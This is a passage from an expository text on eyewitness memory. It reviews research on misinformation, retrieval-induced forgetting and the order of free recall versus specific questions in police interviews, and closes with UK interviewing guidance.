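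Pressing a witness can therefore introduce errors into later accounts as well as the first. When the customer guesses at something she first said she didn't know, the officer can discount the answer because he has heard her hesitate. But if she repeats it a month later as a confident memory, they may both fail to recognise it as a guess.

### Whether the original memory survives

For much of the 1980s, psychologists argued about whether someone who saw a hammer but later reports a screwdriver has lost the memory of the hammer. The older view was that misinformation harms the original memory, either by overwriting it or by making it harder to reach. In 1985, McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that it may do neither.

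In the standard test, people see a man with a hammer, receive misleading information about a screwdriver, and then choose which tool they saw. Those given the misleading information choose the hammer less often than those who weren't, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they have lost a memory of it. Some may never have noticed the hammer and pick the screwdriver because it is the only tool they have heard about. Others may remember both but assume that the experimenter knows better.

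McCloskey and Zaragoza replaced the suggested screwdriver in the test with a new tool, such as a wrench, that nobody had seen or mentioned. People who never noticed the hammer now have to guess, whether or not they were misled, and people who remember it can no longer defer to the suggestion by choosing the screwdriver. If misinformation damages memory, misled people should still do worse than people who were not misled, but in these experiments they did not.

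To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose that 40% of people remember the hammer and the rest have no memory of the tool. Anyone with no basis for an answer guesses and is right half the time. In the misled groups, half of those who don't remember the hammer accept the screwdriver when the test offers it.

| Group (invented figures) | Hammer or screwdriver: correct | Hammer or wrench: correct |
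|---|---|---|
| Not misled, 40% remember | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, 40% still remember | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, only 30% still remember | 47.5% | 65% |

In the middle row, the standard test shows a loss of 15 points although nobody has forgotten anything, while the modified test correctly shows no loss. In the bottom row, the modified test understates forgetting. A quarter of the people who once remembered the hammer have forgotten it, but the score falls by only 5 points because half of them guess right.

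Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test was too insensitive to detect such small losses. They preferred a test that gives more options and records how sure people are, such as one where a person divides 100 points among four tools. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and the others 10 each, while someone with no idea would give each tool 25. When William Benzing repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure with such a test, misled people did worse even though the suggested item was not among the options. The effect was substantially smaller than with the standard test, however, so Loftus and colleagues accepted that much of the usual misinformation effect may come from people who never took in the original detail. Benzing's experiment was an undergraduate honours thesis at Loftus's own university, so it is weak evidence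 on whether memories change.

Their other reply was about blended memories. In earlier experiments, people saw slides of a green car driving past an accident, and some then received information that it was blue. When asked to match the car to one of 30 coloured strips, the misled people tended to choose blue or a bluish green. A person who picks bluish green seems to have kept some memory of the original colour and mixed it with the suggested one. People who must choose between a hammer and a wrench cannot report a mixture.

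McCloskey and Zaragoza also had an explanation for the blended colours. Someone who remembers seeing green and being told blue might deliberately choose a colour in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people were so sure of their blended colours. But being sure of an answer doesn't show that it comes from a single altered memory, and Loftus and colleagues conceded that it may be impossible to find out whether the parts of a blend are stored together or combined only when someone asks.

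Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, replaced the forced choice with yes/no questions, which let a person who remembers both the hammer and the screwdriver say yes to both. A "no" to the hammer is harder to interpret. The person may have lost the memory, or she may still have it but reason that if the man was holding a screwdriver, he can't have been holding a hammer.

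The dispute is partly about what "memory" should mean. Loftus and colleagues separate the stored trace from the report, and everyone in the argument agrees that misinformation can change the report. For the officer, that is the main danger, since he has only the customer's report. How the misinformation changed her report matters more if he wants to correct it. If she mentions a knife because she assumes that he knows more than she does, he could tell her that he wasn't there and that his questions may be wrong. That warning would help less if she now sincerely remembered the knife. Simple deference probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since in an earlier experiment by Loftus and two colleagues, only 12% of misled people were clearly just giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

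### When the detail is true

A true detail in a question can also cause a problem. Loftus gives an example while reviewing early experiments on the order of narrative and questions. A bystander describes a car accident to the police and doesn't mention the brakes. An officer then asks, "Did you hear the brakes screeching?" In her next account, she includes the screeching brakes. The brakes did screech, so her account is now more complete and no less accurate, but nobody can tell whether she remembered the sound when asked or learned of it from the question.

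Investigators use witnesses to check facts as well as to collect them. Suppose the shopkeeper has told the officer in the shop case that the man had a knife, and the officer wants to know whether to believe it. If the customer mentions a knife before anyone has asked her about one, two people have reported it independently, provided they haven't talked to each other. If she mentions it only after the officer asks, she may be partly repeating the shopkeeper's statement, which she learned from the question.

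Invented numbers can again show the size of the loss. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that there was a knife. If there was one, a customer standing by the fridges has a 30% chance of mentioning it unprompted, and if there wasn't, she has a 1% chance of mentioning one by mistake. If she mentions a knife, the odds that there was one are 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Now suppose he asks about the knife first, which raises the two chances to 50% and 15%. If she includes a knife in her later account, the odds are only 50 to 15, or about 77%. His question made her more likely to report a real knife, but it also made her report much weaker evidence that there was one.

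An early question can also lead several witnesses to report the same detail. If the officer asks five customers about "the knife" and three of them later describe one, their statements seem to corroborate each other, but the knife may have come from his question. To judge the agreement, a reader needs to know what he asked and when, which a written summary in the witnesses' own words does not usually include.

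The two standard scores for an account don't show whether a detail came from the witness's memory or from an earlier question. If the brakes did screech, an experimenter will count that as a correct detail even if the witness learned it from a question. A free account given after questions may therefore score well partly because the witness is repeating true facts from them, and researchers comparing the two orders have to allow for that.

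Taking the free account first gives the officer a record of what the customer said before he had told her anything. Later questions can still change her memory, and an early test can even make people more open to misinformation, an effect called retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

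## How early questions reduce what is recalled unprompted

Early questions can also lead a witness to leave details out of a free account. Suppose the officer asks the customer about the man's jacket, height and hair, and she answers correctly. None of the questions is misleading. When she then describes the robbery in her own words, she may leave out his gloves, which she would have mentioned if the officer had let her speak first. Three memory processes could cause this: retrieval-induced forgetting, part-list cuing and output interference. Short questions may also get her used to giving short answers.

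### How recalling one detail can hinder another

Retrieval-induced forgetting occurs when recalling some details makes related details harder to recall later. In the standard experiment, which Anderson, Bjork and Bjork introduced in 1994, people study pairs such as fruit–orange, fruit–banana and furniture–chair. They then practise recalling half of the fruits from prompts such as "fruit–or". In a later test, they do well on "orange" but worse on "banana" than on "chair", although they practised neither "banana" nor "chair". Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014) repeated the procedure in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting* and found the effect both in students and in people recruited online.

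In experiments, reminding people of a few items from a set tends to reduce their recall of the rest, an effect called part-list cuing. The officer might give such a reminder by telling the customer that other witnesses have mentioned the man's cap and scarf, then asking what else he was wearing.

Output interference is the tendency for each item a person recalls to make the next one harder to recall. *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting* (Bäuml and Kliegl, 2025) reviews early experiments in which people recalled words one category at a time and often remembered fewer from the categories tested later.

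Researchers mainly explain retrieval-induced forgetting by inhibition or blocking. The inhibition explanation is that "banana" competes with "orange" during practice, so the mind suppresses "banana" to retrieve "orange". The blocking explanation is that "banana" is as strong as before, but practice has made "orange" so strong that it keeps coming to mind instead. Blocking should matter less when a prompt points directly at the missing item. Yet people still do worse on "banana" when the prompt is "yellow", and even when they only have to recognise the word, which favours inhibition. Bäuml and Kliegl conclude that both processes contribute and that blocking matters most in tests with few specific cues, which include free accounts.

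### The missing wallet

Shaw, Bjork and Handal (1995), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting in an eyewitness-memory paradigm*, looked for the effect in memory for a crime scene. They asked 80 students to imagine leaving a party and finding their wallet missing from their jacket. The students then watched 21 slides, for five seconds each, representing their search of the bedroom where the jacket had been. The room contained eight college sweatshirts and eight schoolbooks, among other objects.

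Over the next 20 minutes or so, half of the students answered three rounds of questions about four items from one group, such as four of the sweatshirts. The first round named each item ("Was there a Harvard sweatshirt on my desk?"). In the later rounds, written as if from a police officer and then a detective, the students had to supply the name. None of the questions was misleading. Between rounds, these students did puzzles and arithmetic. The control group did similar tasks throughout and answered no questions about the slides. Everyone then listed as many of the sweatshirts and schoolbooks as they could. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of items.

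| Students | Items | Recalled | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned | The four they were asked about | 75.0% | 3.0 of 4 |
| Questioned | The other four in the same group | 35.0% | 1.4 of 4 |
| Questioned | All eight in the other group | 52.8% | 4.2 of 8 |
| Control | All sixteen | 51.1% | 8.2 of 16 |

Compared with the control group, the questioned students recalled nearly a third fewer of the items related to those they had practised. Their memory for the other set of items was no worse. If the same pattern held in the shop, questions about the man's jacket and hair would be more likely to impair the customer's memory of his gloves than her memory of the side door.

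The questioned students listed slightly more items overall than the control group, about 8.6 against 8.2, because the gain on practised items slightly outweighed the loss on related ones. A completeness score for the whole list would therefore hide this loss. But an investigator already has answers to the questions he has asked, and wants new information from the free account. The questioned students recalled about 5.6 of the twelve items that nobody had asked about, roughly half an item fewer than the 6.1 expected from the control group's rate.

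This loss probably came from all three memory processes. The first round of questions named some items, which could have caused part-list cuing. The students also tended to list practised items early. These made up 76.5% of the first three items they recalled from the questioned group, but only 52.5% of the last four. Output interference could then have made the remaining items harder to recall. Shaw and colleagues chose not to separate the processes because real questioning often mixes them.

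### Later experiments with witnesses

MacLeod (2002), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting in eyewitness memory*, found the effect in recall of household goods supposedly stolen in burglaries and of descriptions of two people suspected of making bogus charity collections. He concluded that output interference did not explain it in either case.

Camp, Wesstein and De Bruin (2012), in *Can questioning induce forgetting?*, controlled for output interference more directly. They also used only questions that a police officer might ask and that did not name the answer, such as "What kind of haircut did he have?" Their 76 students watched a 50-second video in which a blond man and a dark-haired man rob someone at a cash machine. The students then answered the same five questions about one robber three times. After a five-minute break, they answered specific questions about ten features of each man.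 The practised questions came last, so that recalling those answers could not interfere with recalling the others.

The students recalled 43.7% of the remaining features of the man they had been questioned about, compared with 52.9% of the equivalent features of the other man. Each set had five features, so the difference was just under half a feature. This suggests that answering questions can cause forgetting even without part-list cuing or output interference, although the effect was fairly small.

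The questions also impaired students' memory of the other robber. After questions about the blond man's haircut, for example, students were worse at recalling the dark-haired man's haircut. They recalled 45.0% of the second man's features that matched the practised questions, against 52.9% of those that did not. Camp and colleagues think this happened because the same question could bring either man's haircut to mind. In the shop, asking what the robber was wearing might make it harder for the customer to remember what the shopkeeper was wearing.

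These experiments did not test open accounts of an event. Camp and colleagues used specific questions in their final test. They describe the test in the wallet experiment as free recall because students could list the items in any order, but the students were asked specifically about sweatshirts and schoolbooks. The effect might be larger in an open account, where the witness has fewer cues to help her retrieve a blocked memory. It might be smaller, because she can follow the order of events instead of trying to recall every item of clothing at once.

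*Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a review of memory research, applies the laboratory findings to police interviews. It suggests that when earlier questioning has made a detail harder to recall, a court might wrongly attribute its absence to poor attention during the crime. This could happen, but it is an inference from experiments with slides and short films.

### When the forgetting disappears or reverses

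The effect seems to be weaker when details belong to one connected story. In an experiment by Chan that Bäuml and Kliegl describe, people read a text in either its proper order or a scrambled one, then answered questions on parts of it. Their memory for the other parts suffered only when the text was scrambled. If the customer remembers the robbery as a sequence in which each action led to the next, recalling one part may help her recall another. This may help less with details that do not affect the story, such as the man's gloves.

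Odinot (2008), in *Eyewitness confidence*, used a more realistic event and much longer delays, and found no forgetting of related details. Sixty-two people watched a 20-minute television programme in which two storylines meet in a car crash. About half of them answered 15 questions after one week and again after three weeks. After five weeks, everyone answered those questions and 15 related ones. On the related questions, people who had been questioned earlier gave an average of 15.7 correct pieces of information, and the others gave 15.2.

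Odinot suggests three possible reasons: the programme told a coherent story, the cues in the paired questions only partly overlapped, and any forgetting may have worn off by the final test. A fourth possible reason lies in the procedure, since each questionnaire began by asking people to describe both storylines in general terms, and this brief account might have protected details that the questions then left out.

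In *Initial retrieval shields against retrieval-induced forgetting*, Racsmány and Keresztes (2015) found that practising recall of part of a word list reduced people's memory for the rest, but not when they had first tried to recall the whole list once. However, a direct comparison between two of the experiments fell just short of statistical significance, and the first test prompted people for every word in turn. A free account is much less thorough, so it may not protect details that the witness leaves out.

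The effect can also disappear with time, though findings differ on how quickly. Meixensperger and Bäuml, in *Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time*, tested people's memory for word lists at four intervals after practice. The effect was present after one minute and after four hours, but not after a day or a week. It disappeared because people forgot the unpractised words more slowly than the control words, so lost words didn't necessarily come back. Two earlier studies, one of them about a witnessed event, still found the effect after a week. How long the effect lasts matters more for a second interview than for the order of the first, in which only minutes separate the questions from the free account.

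The delay before questioning may matter more to an officer, because a longer delay can reverse the effect. Most experiments start the practice within five minutes of study, whereas police usually arrive later. According to Bäuml and Kliegl, when people practise some items at least 10 or 20 minutes after studying them, they often recall the other items better. This has happened with both prose passages and word lists, and with lists after delays of up to a week. Recalling one item probably brings back the mental setting in which the person learned it, and that setting then acts as a cue for the rest. An officer who asks about the jacket an hour after the robbery might therefore help the customer remember the gloves.

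This benefit is not reliable, however. In one experiment, recalling individual items caused forgetting again when people had first spent a minute recalling their thoughts and feelings from just before the study session. Presumably they had already recovered the setting, so recalling the items did little more to restore it. Interviewers often ask witnesses to rebuild the setting of an event in a similar way. *New evidence on the suggestibility of memory* (2002) also reports forgetting when practice began a day after people took in the material. These results give no firm basis for predicting whether a few fair questions, asked hours after a crime, will help or harm the account that follows.

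### Learning to give short answers

Fisher and Geiselman think a run of short questions teaches a witness to answer briefly, a view also found in the British guidance. She also learns to wait for the officer to choose the subject. If he later says "Tell me everything", she may give two sentences and stop, expecting another question. She still remembers other details, such as the gloves someone wore, but has not searched her memory for them or has assumed that he would ask if they mattered.

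Unlike retrieval-induced forgetting, a habit of short answers should make the whole account less detailed, including parts unrelated to the earlier questions. In the wallet experiment, questions about one group of items did not reduce recall of the other group, so there is no sign that the students had learned to say less. But the experiment provides little evidence about conversation, because the students answered only 12 questions, in a written booklet with no officer waiting to speak, and the final task plainly asked for a list.

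Fisher and Geiselman's explanation is plausible, but its support comes mostly from observing police interviews, where it is hard to tell cause from effect. Short questions may make witnesses say less, but an officer may also ask short questions because a witness says little. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to assign the style of questioning at random and then ask for an open account.

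### Which processes also affect free recall

Output interference occurs in free recall too. As the customer describes the man's shouting and the money, recalling each detail may make the next harder to recall, even though the officer is silent. Henry Roediger called retrieval a "self-limiting process" for this kind of reason (Bjork, Bjork and Caughey, 2007). Because output interference occurs in either order, it is not by itself a reason to prefer one.

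Some retrieval-induced forgetting is likely during free recall, though perhaps less than after repeated questions about a few details. Shaw and colleagues argue that it should not occur when people try to recall everything, because they have no need to suppress some items in favour of others. In experiments where people recall a whole event several times, they often add details on later attempts. But a real free account is always partly selective, and Bäuml and Kliegl think inhibition can also build up during a single test, as earlier answers suppress later ones.

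Part-list cuing occurs only when someone supplies items, so an uninterrupted free account avoids it. Starting with a free account also means the witness doesn't learn to give short answers from a run of short questions. These two processes are clearer reasons to put free recall first, although the evidence about short answers is weaker.

When a process affects both stages, the order may still determine which details are at risk. If the customer speaks first and her own account makes the gloves harder to recall, the officer can cue her directly by asking "Was he wearing anything on his hands?" If his questions come first and make her forget something he doesn't know about, he has no reason to ask about it, and her free account may be his only chance to learn of it.

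## Experiments that reversed the order

In the wallet experiment, the comparison group answered no questions before listing the sweatshirts and schoolbooks. But an officer has to ask his questions at some point. To decide when, he needs a comparison of two complete interviews with the same questions and the same open request in opposite orders. Psychologists began making this comparison in the 1920s, but their results provide more evidence about witnesses' answers and confidence than about the free account.

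### Three early experiments

Loftus summarises three early experiments in her 1975 report. In the first, Cady (1924) asked people for both a narrative and answers to questions, and reversed the order for some of them. Their testimony was more accurate when the narrative came first. Snee and Lush (1941) found the same and broke the result down by type of response. With the narrative first, people gave more correct responses and fewer "I don't know" responses, while the number of wrong responses hardly changed.

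People mostly say "I don't know" when asked a question, so at least part of this difference was probably in the answers to questions. Giving a narrative first might have helped people remember more, or it might have made them more willing to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith's model may help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a customer who goes straight to the officer's forty questions gets 20 right and 12 wrong, and says "don't know" to 8. If a narrative beforehand only lowered her report criterion, she might attempt four of those eight and get half of them right, for a total of 22 right and 14 wrong. If the narrative helped her remember, she might get all four right, for a total of 24 right and 12 wrong. Snee and Lush's result looks more like the second case.

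Giving a narrative first might improve later answers by acting as practice for the questions. That would be an advantage of starting with free recall, but it has nothing to do with contamination. Questions could also act as practice for a narrative, so an experimenter has to check whether the answers gain more from following the narrative than the narrative gains from following the questions. Loftus doesn't say whether the early experimenters scored the two stages separately or together.

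In the third experiment, Whitely and McGeoch (1927) concluded that giving a narrative and then answering questions helped people give another narrative 30, 60, 90 and 120 days later. Loftus describes this first as an effect of the order and then as an effect of adding questions after a narrative, which are different comparisons. If the comparison group only gave a narrative, the result doesn't show which stage should come first. Loftus also points out that the questions may have told people facts they had forgotten, as in her example of the screeching brakes.

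Loftus complains that the early investigators generally gave too little detail to make their findings clear. Her summary doesn't give sample sizes, question wording or the size of any difference. The wording matters because Cady's questions may have been leading. If they were, Cady's result would show the danger of starting with leading questions, and fair questions might do much less harm. These experiments therefore favour putting the narrative first, but they don't show how much an officer would lose by starting with questions.

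Later advice seems to rest largely on comparisons between free reports and answers to questions, rather than on experiments that reversed their order. In *Effective Interrogation of the Eyewitness*, Hilgard and Loftus (1979) call a free report followed by specific questions the "optimal combination" just after summarising how the two are known to differ in accuracy and completeness. Those differences are a good reason to use both, but they would exist even if the order had no effect.

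### One interview in three orders

Caso, Gabbert and Dando (2024), in *Eyewitness confidence in the interviewing context*, compared three orders of questioning. They mainly studied how confident witnesses feel and whether that confidence is justified. They showed 124 students and university staff a 100-second film in which two men disguise themselves in a hidden part of a shop and then rob it. When a customer tries to intervene, one of the men pushes him to the floor.

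After a three-minute break, one group answered 89 questions in random order and then gave a free account. The other two groups gave the free account first. For the free account, people imagined that the researcher knew nothing about the crime and wrote down everything they could remember. They answered the questions aloud, and the researcher told them to give an answer even when they were unsure.

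The two groups that began with free recall differed in the order of the questions that followed. While each person rated their confidence in the details of their free account, two assistants compared the account with the list of 89 questions. A question was compatible if it concerned something the person had mentioned, and incompatible otherwise. If someone had written about a dark-haired robber, for example, "How old was the dark-haired robber?" was compatible. On average, 41 questions were compatible. One group answered the compatible questions first, and the other answered them last.

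At several points, people rated their confidence in their memory of the whole event from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages.

| Time of rating | Questions, then free recall | Free recall, then compatible questions, then incompatible | Free recall, then incompatible questions, then compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interview | 62.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| After the first stage | 45.6 | 68.1 | 63.9 |
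| After the first set of follow-up questions | – | 68.6 | 42.5 |
| At the end | 54.2 | 54.8 | 47.3 |

After the first stage, people who had begun with questions were about 20 points less confident than those who had begun with free recall. This comparison mixes the order of the stages with the type of recall, because at that point one group had answered 89 questions and the others had only written a free account. Once everyone had done both stages, the differences in confidence between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

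Confidence seems to have depended mainly on the incompatible questions. It fell by 21 points when these came straight after free recall, by 14 when they came last, and by 17 when the two kinds were mixed together. The compatible questions alone caused no significant change. Caso and colleagues suggest that people notice gaps in their memory when they face incompatible questions, and then use this recent difficulty to judge how well they remember the whole event.

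A temporary loss of confidence could still matter in the middle of an interview. The customer in the corner shop may struggle with ten questions about the man's shoes, watch and accent, and decide that she didn't see much. If the officer then asks for the whole story, she may hold back details she would have reported if he had asked for it first. But people in the questions-first group became about 9 points more confident after giving their free account, so telling the story may have reassured them.

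### Feeling sure and being right

Caso and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each detail they reported. The researchers analyzed only the ratings for details that people had not already given in free recall, because repeating a detail can make a person surer of it. People were about 24 points more confident in their answers to compatible questions than to incompatible ones. The order of the questions had a smaller effect, as people who answered the compatible ones first were about 6 points more confident across all the questions, with a plausible range from almost zero to 12.

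The researchers used three measures to check whether this confidence was justified. The first, the calibration index, compares how sure people are with how often they are right. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers by level of confidence. If *n* answers share a confidence level *c*, and a proportion *p* of them are correct, then over all *N* answers:

Calibration index = the sum of *n*(*c* − *p*)² for every level, divided by *N*

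A calibration index of 0 is perfect. The second measure subtracts the overall proportion correct from average confidence, so a negative score means people were less sure than they should have been. Suppose a witness gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten with 30% confidence and gets five right. Both gaps are 0.2, so her calibration index is 0.04. She scores 0 on the second measure because her overconfidence in the first ten answers cancels out her underconfidence in the other ten, making her average confidence and her overall accuracy both 60%.

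The third measure, discrimination, scores resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Compatible first: compatible | Compatible first: incompatible | Incompatible first: compatible | Incompatible first: incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration index | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Over- or underconfidence | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
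| Discrimination | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Discrimination was better for compatible questions in either order, but calibration was better for them only when they came first. People who began with the incompatible questions were also more underconfident throughout, even on the compatible questions that followed. An officer might discount a correct detail because the witness sounds hesitant after a run of questions she couldn't answer well. Calibration was far from perfect even in the better order. People were slightly overconfident when they felt very sure and noticeably underconfident at the lower end of the scale.

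The order of questions can affect confidence even when witnesses give no free account. In an online experiment, 102 people watched a video of an electrician stealing from an empty house, then answered 30 questions with two options each. Half started with the questions that an earlier group had felt most confident about and ended with the hardest, while the others answered them in reverse order. The two groups got about the same number right. But those who began with the hard questions were less confident in their memory and, after adjusting for their real scores, estimated that they had got about two fewer questions right.

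The same thing happened with 220 people who had to produce their own answers, and with 205 people who watched a different video. Averaged over the three experiments, beginning with the hard questions lowered people's estimates of their own scores by about 10% of the test. In related experiments, people acting as jurors read a witness's answers and her confidence in each one. They thought she had got more right when her confident answers came first. These experiments suggest that early difficulty can affect how both a witness and a listener judge all her evidence, but they don't show whether it changes what she would say in a free account.

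### What people remembered

Caso and colleagues also report how many details people got right and wrong, but only for the 83 people who began with free recall. The last row of the table combines the two sets of questions, so its accuracy figures come from the group totals.

| Stage | Compatible first: correct | Compatible first: wrong | Compatible first: accuracy | Incompatible first: correct | Incompatible first: wrong | Incompatible first: accuracy |
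|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 47.5 | 3.8 | 92.7% | 41.3 | 2.8 | 93.7% |
| Compatible questions | 35.8 | 7.2 | 83.3% | 31.9 | 7.1 | 82.3% |
| Incompatible questions | 23.8 | 20.9 | 53.7% | 27.0 | 21.7 | 55.2% |
| All questions | 59.7 | 28.1 | 68.0% | 58.9 | 28.8 | 67.2% |

Changing the order of the two sets of questions made almost no difference to the total number of correct details or mistakes. When the compatible questions came first, people gave an average of less than one extra correct detail and avoided less than one mistake. As in the online experiments, the order affected how sure people felt much more than how well they answered.

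In one apparent exception, compatible questions produced 12 more correct details than incompatible ones when they came first, but only about 5 more when they came second. Caso and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that compatible questions may work better at the start. However, the difference was no longer significant when they counted only new details. One group also answered about four more compatible questions on average than the other, a difference of borderline significance that might explain some of the gap.

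The difference in accuracy between compatible and incompatible questions was much larger, at 28 points, and it remained when the researchers counted only new details. They conclude that interviewers should limit incompatible questions. That is reasonable advice for avoiding wrong answers, but the figures don't show that asking about something a witness has already mentioned makes her more accurate. She may have mentioned the dark-haired robber because she had a good view of him, in which case she would probably answer questions about him accurately at any point in the interview.

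The instruction to answer every question probably widened the gap. Participants had to guess about details they had not noticed, such as a robber's shoes, and questions about those details were more likely to be incompatible. The 54% accuracy for incompatible questions may therefore not apply to witnesses who can decline to answer.

The group that began with questions could help separate these explanations. A researcher could sort that group's answers by whether each person later mentioned the topic in free recall. If answers on the mentioned topics were also about 83% accurate, the other groups' high accuracy on such topics could not be the result of giving a free account first. The sorting would be imperfect because the questions might have prompted people to mention some topics they would otherwise have left out.

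### The missing comparison

Some people in the experiment gave a free account after answering questions, but the paper reports only their confidence ratings, not how many correct or wrong details their accounts contained. So we can't tell from it whether the early questions contaminated those accounts or made them less complete. Caso and colleagues say their findings strongly support beginning with free recall. The confidence results give some support for this, but the memory results compare different kinds of questions within interviews that all began with free recall.

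The researchers have put their data in an online archive. If the files include scores for the missing free accounts, someone could make the comparison without running a new experiment. The comparison would be worth making, although several features of the procedure would make the result hard to apply to a police interview.

People who had to answer all 89 questions may have invented details and later remembered them as real, as in Zaragoza's experiments on forced fabrication. Their free accounts might then contain more mistakes than those of witnesses who could say "I don't know". The questions might also make the accounts more complete, because they contained facts people had forgotten, such as the robbers' disguises.

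The timing also differed. People who began with free recall wrote their accounts a few minutes after the film. Those who began with the questions had to answer all 89 and rate their confidence in each answer before writing their accounts, and the whole session took at least an hour. If the accounts written after the questions were shorter, some of the loss might be due to the extra delay or to tiredness.

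Chance differences between groups could also hide a fairly large effect or be mistaken for one. The two groups that began with free recall did the same things up to the end of that stage, yet one gave about six more correct details than the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the questions-first group had given six fewer correct details, it would be hard to know whether the questions were the cause.

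### A decisive test

A better experiment would show everyone the same event, use one fixed list of questions, and randomly assign people to give a free account before or after the questions. Both the account and the answers would be spoken, so that a difference between writing and talking could not affect the result. The experimenter would tell everyone before the interview that they could say "I don't know".

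Beginning with free recall lets interviewers use the account to choose their questions, a practical advantage that a fixed list would leave out. But if each group got different questions, nobody could tell whether the order or the choice of questions caused the result. A second experiment could let interviewers choose their own questions in both orders and measure how much the usual order gains from this.

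People who have already answered questions may leave details out of their free account because they don't want to repeat themselves. Caso and colleagues' instruction to imagine that the researcher knows nothing about the crime would help with this. People who answer questions first also give their free account later, so a third group could do an unrelated task for as long as the questions take, then give a free account. If this group reported as much as people who began with free recall, and more than people who began with questions, the delay would not explain the loss of detail.

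The experimenter would score the free account and the whole interview separately, because one order could produce the better free account and the other the better interview overall. The earlier shop example gives invented results for free recall first. Suppose a comparable customer answers the forty questions first and also gets 24 right and 12 wrong. She then gives a free account with 18 correct details, 16 of them repeated from her answers, and 4 wrong details, 2 of them repeated. Suppose also that any correct detail that doesn't overlap with the answers concerns something no question covered.

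| Invented figures | Free recall first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details in the free account | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong details in the free account | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the free account | 92% | 82% |
| Correct details in the whole interview | 27 | 26 |
| Wrong details in the whole interview | 13 | 14 |
| Accuracy of the whole interview | 67.5% | 65% |
| Correct details that no question covered | 3 | 2 |

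In these results, the free account contains more correct details when the questions come first but is more accurate when they come afterward, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about which order is better. Over the whole interview, the two orders differ by only one correct detail and one mistake. That difference might still matter if the missing detail was the side door, which the officer didn't know to ask about.

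Scorers should also record whether the earlier questions mentioned each detail in the free account, asked for it without naming it, or did not touch on it. If a question mentioned a detail, the officer learns little about the witness's own memory from hearing it repeated, even if it is true. If a question asked for a detail without naming it, the witness may have recalled it better later because of the practice. The questions could help or harm recall of the remaining details only indirectly. Scoring the three groups separately would help to show whether early questions had supplied information, strengthened some memories or made others harder to recall.

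An experimenter could measure contamination more directly by putting a false detail into some of the questions. In *Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview*, Fisher and Geiselman (1988) asked about an intruder's backpack using three versions of a question. One correctly called the backpack blue, one falsely called it green, and one gave no colour. All participants had already written a narrative, so this did not test the effect of order. But an experimenter could use the same three versions in both orders and count how often participants mentioned a green backpack in their free accounts. If they did so only when the questions came first, the question would be the likely source.

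Finally, the groups would have to be large enough. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In Caso and colleagues' experiment, the number of correct details in a free account varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 14.6. With about 41 people in each group, an experimenter could reliably detect a difference of nine details, which is about a fifth of an average account. Detecting a difference of four details would require about 210 people per group. Mistakes are rarer and vary less, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so about 130 people per group would be enough to detect one extra mistake per account.

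Recruiting this many people would be easier online, but a written questionnaire would be a poor test of whether witnesses learn to give short answers when they are asked short questions. The experimenter would need interviewers to ask the questions aloud and wait for a reply.

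## Moving from the free account to specific questions

The experiments that reversed the order leave its benefits uncertain, but official guidance still specifies which order interviewers should use. In England and Wales, this guidance is *Achieving Best Evidence*, which the UK Government first published in 2002 and has revised three times. It is advisory, but an interviewer who departs from it significantly may have to justify doing so in court. It covers witnesses whom the police class as vulnerable, intimidated or significant, though its sequence would also suit the shop customer.

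### Before the account

The officer starts with a few minutes of ordinary conversation. He might say "Tell me about your job" rather than "Do you work nearby?", because the UK Government wants witnesses to get used to giving long answers before the important part begins. A long chat can tire or confuse a witness, so he keeps it brief, and he can skip it if the customer is anxious to start.

He then explains the ground rules. He tells her that he will ask for her account first and questions afterwards, and that he wasn't in the shop and doesn't know what happened. She should say so if she doesn't know an answer or doesn't understand a question, and correct him if he gets something wrong.

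Permission to say "I don't know" should stop the customer from answering questions with details she would have been too unsure to include in her free account. *Tell me more about this…* (Kontogianni et al., 2020) cites experiments in which this permission reduced guessing and improved accuracy when witnesses were asked both answerable and unanswerable questions. If the interviewer also tells her that he wasn't there, she should be less likely to defer to him about details such as the knife.

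The officer also asks the witness for detail, including details that seem trivial or that the witness only partly remembers. People learn to keep their answers short in everyday conversation, and a witness may leave out things she assumes the police already know. A partial memory can be useful because one customer might remember two characters of a number plate and another customer a third.

This request conflicts somewhat with a warning not to guess, since it encourages her to report weaker memories. One solution is to ask her to include doubtful details but say that she is unsure of them. Paulo, Jones and Mendes (2020) found in *Testing Two Retrieval Strategies to Enhance Eyewitness Memory* that details witnesses qualified with words like "maybe" or "I think" were 12 to 27 percentage points less accurate than details they stated plainly. An officer who writes "dark jacket" when the customer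 said "I think it was a dark jacket" therefore probably loses useful information.

Finally, he helps her reinstate the context, which means recalling the setting in which she formed the memory. He might say, "Think back to being in the shop. Think about where you were standing, what you could see and hear, and how you felt. Take your time." These thoughts may act as retrieval cues because they match what she encoded. He has to leave the details to her, though. If he asked her to picture the man at the till holding a knife, he would be suggesting the knife before she had said anything.

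### The uninterrupted account

The officer now says, "Tell me everything you remember about what happened in the shop." The UK Government advises starting with the incident because questions about the background can delay or divert the account.

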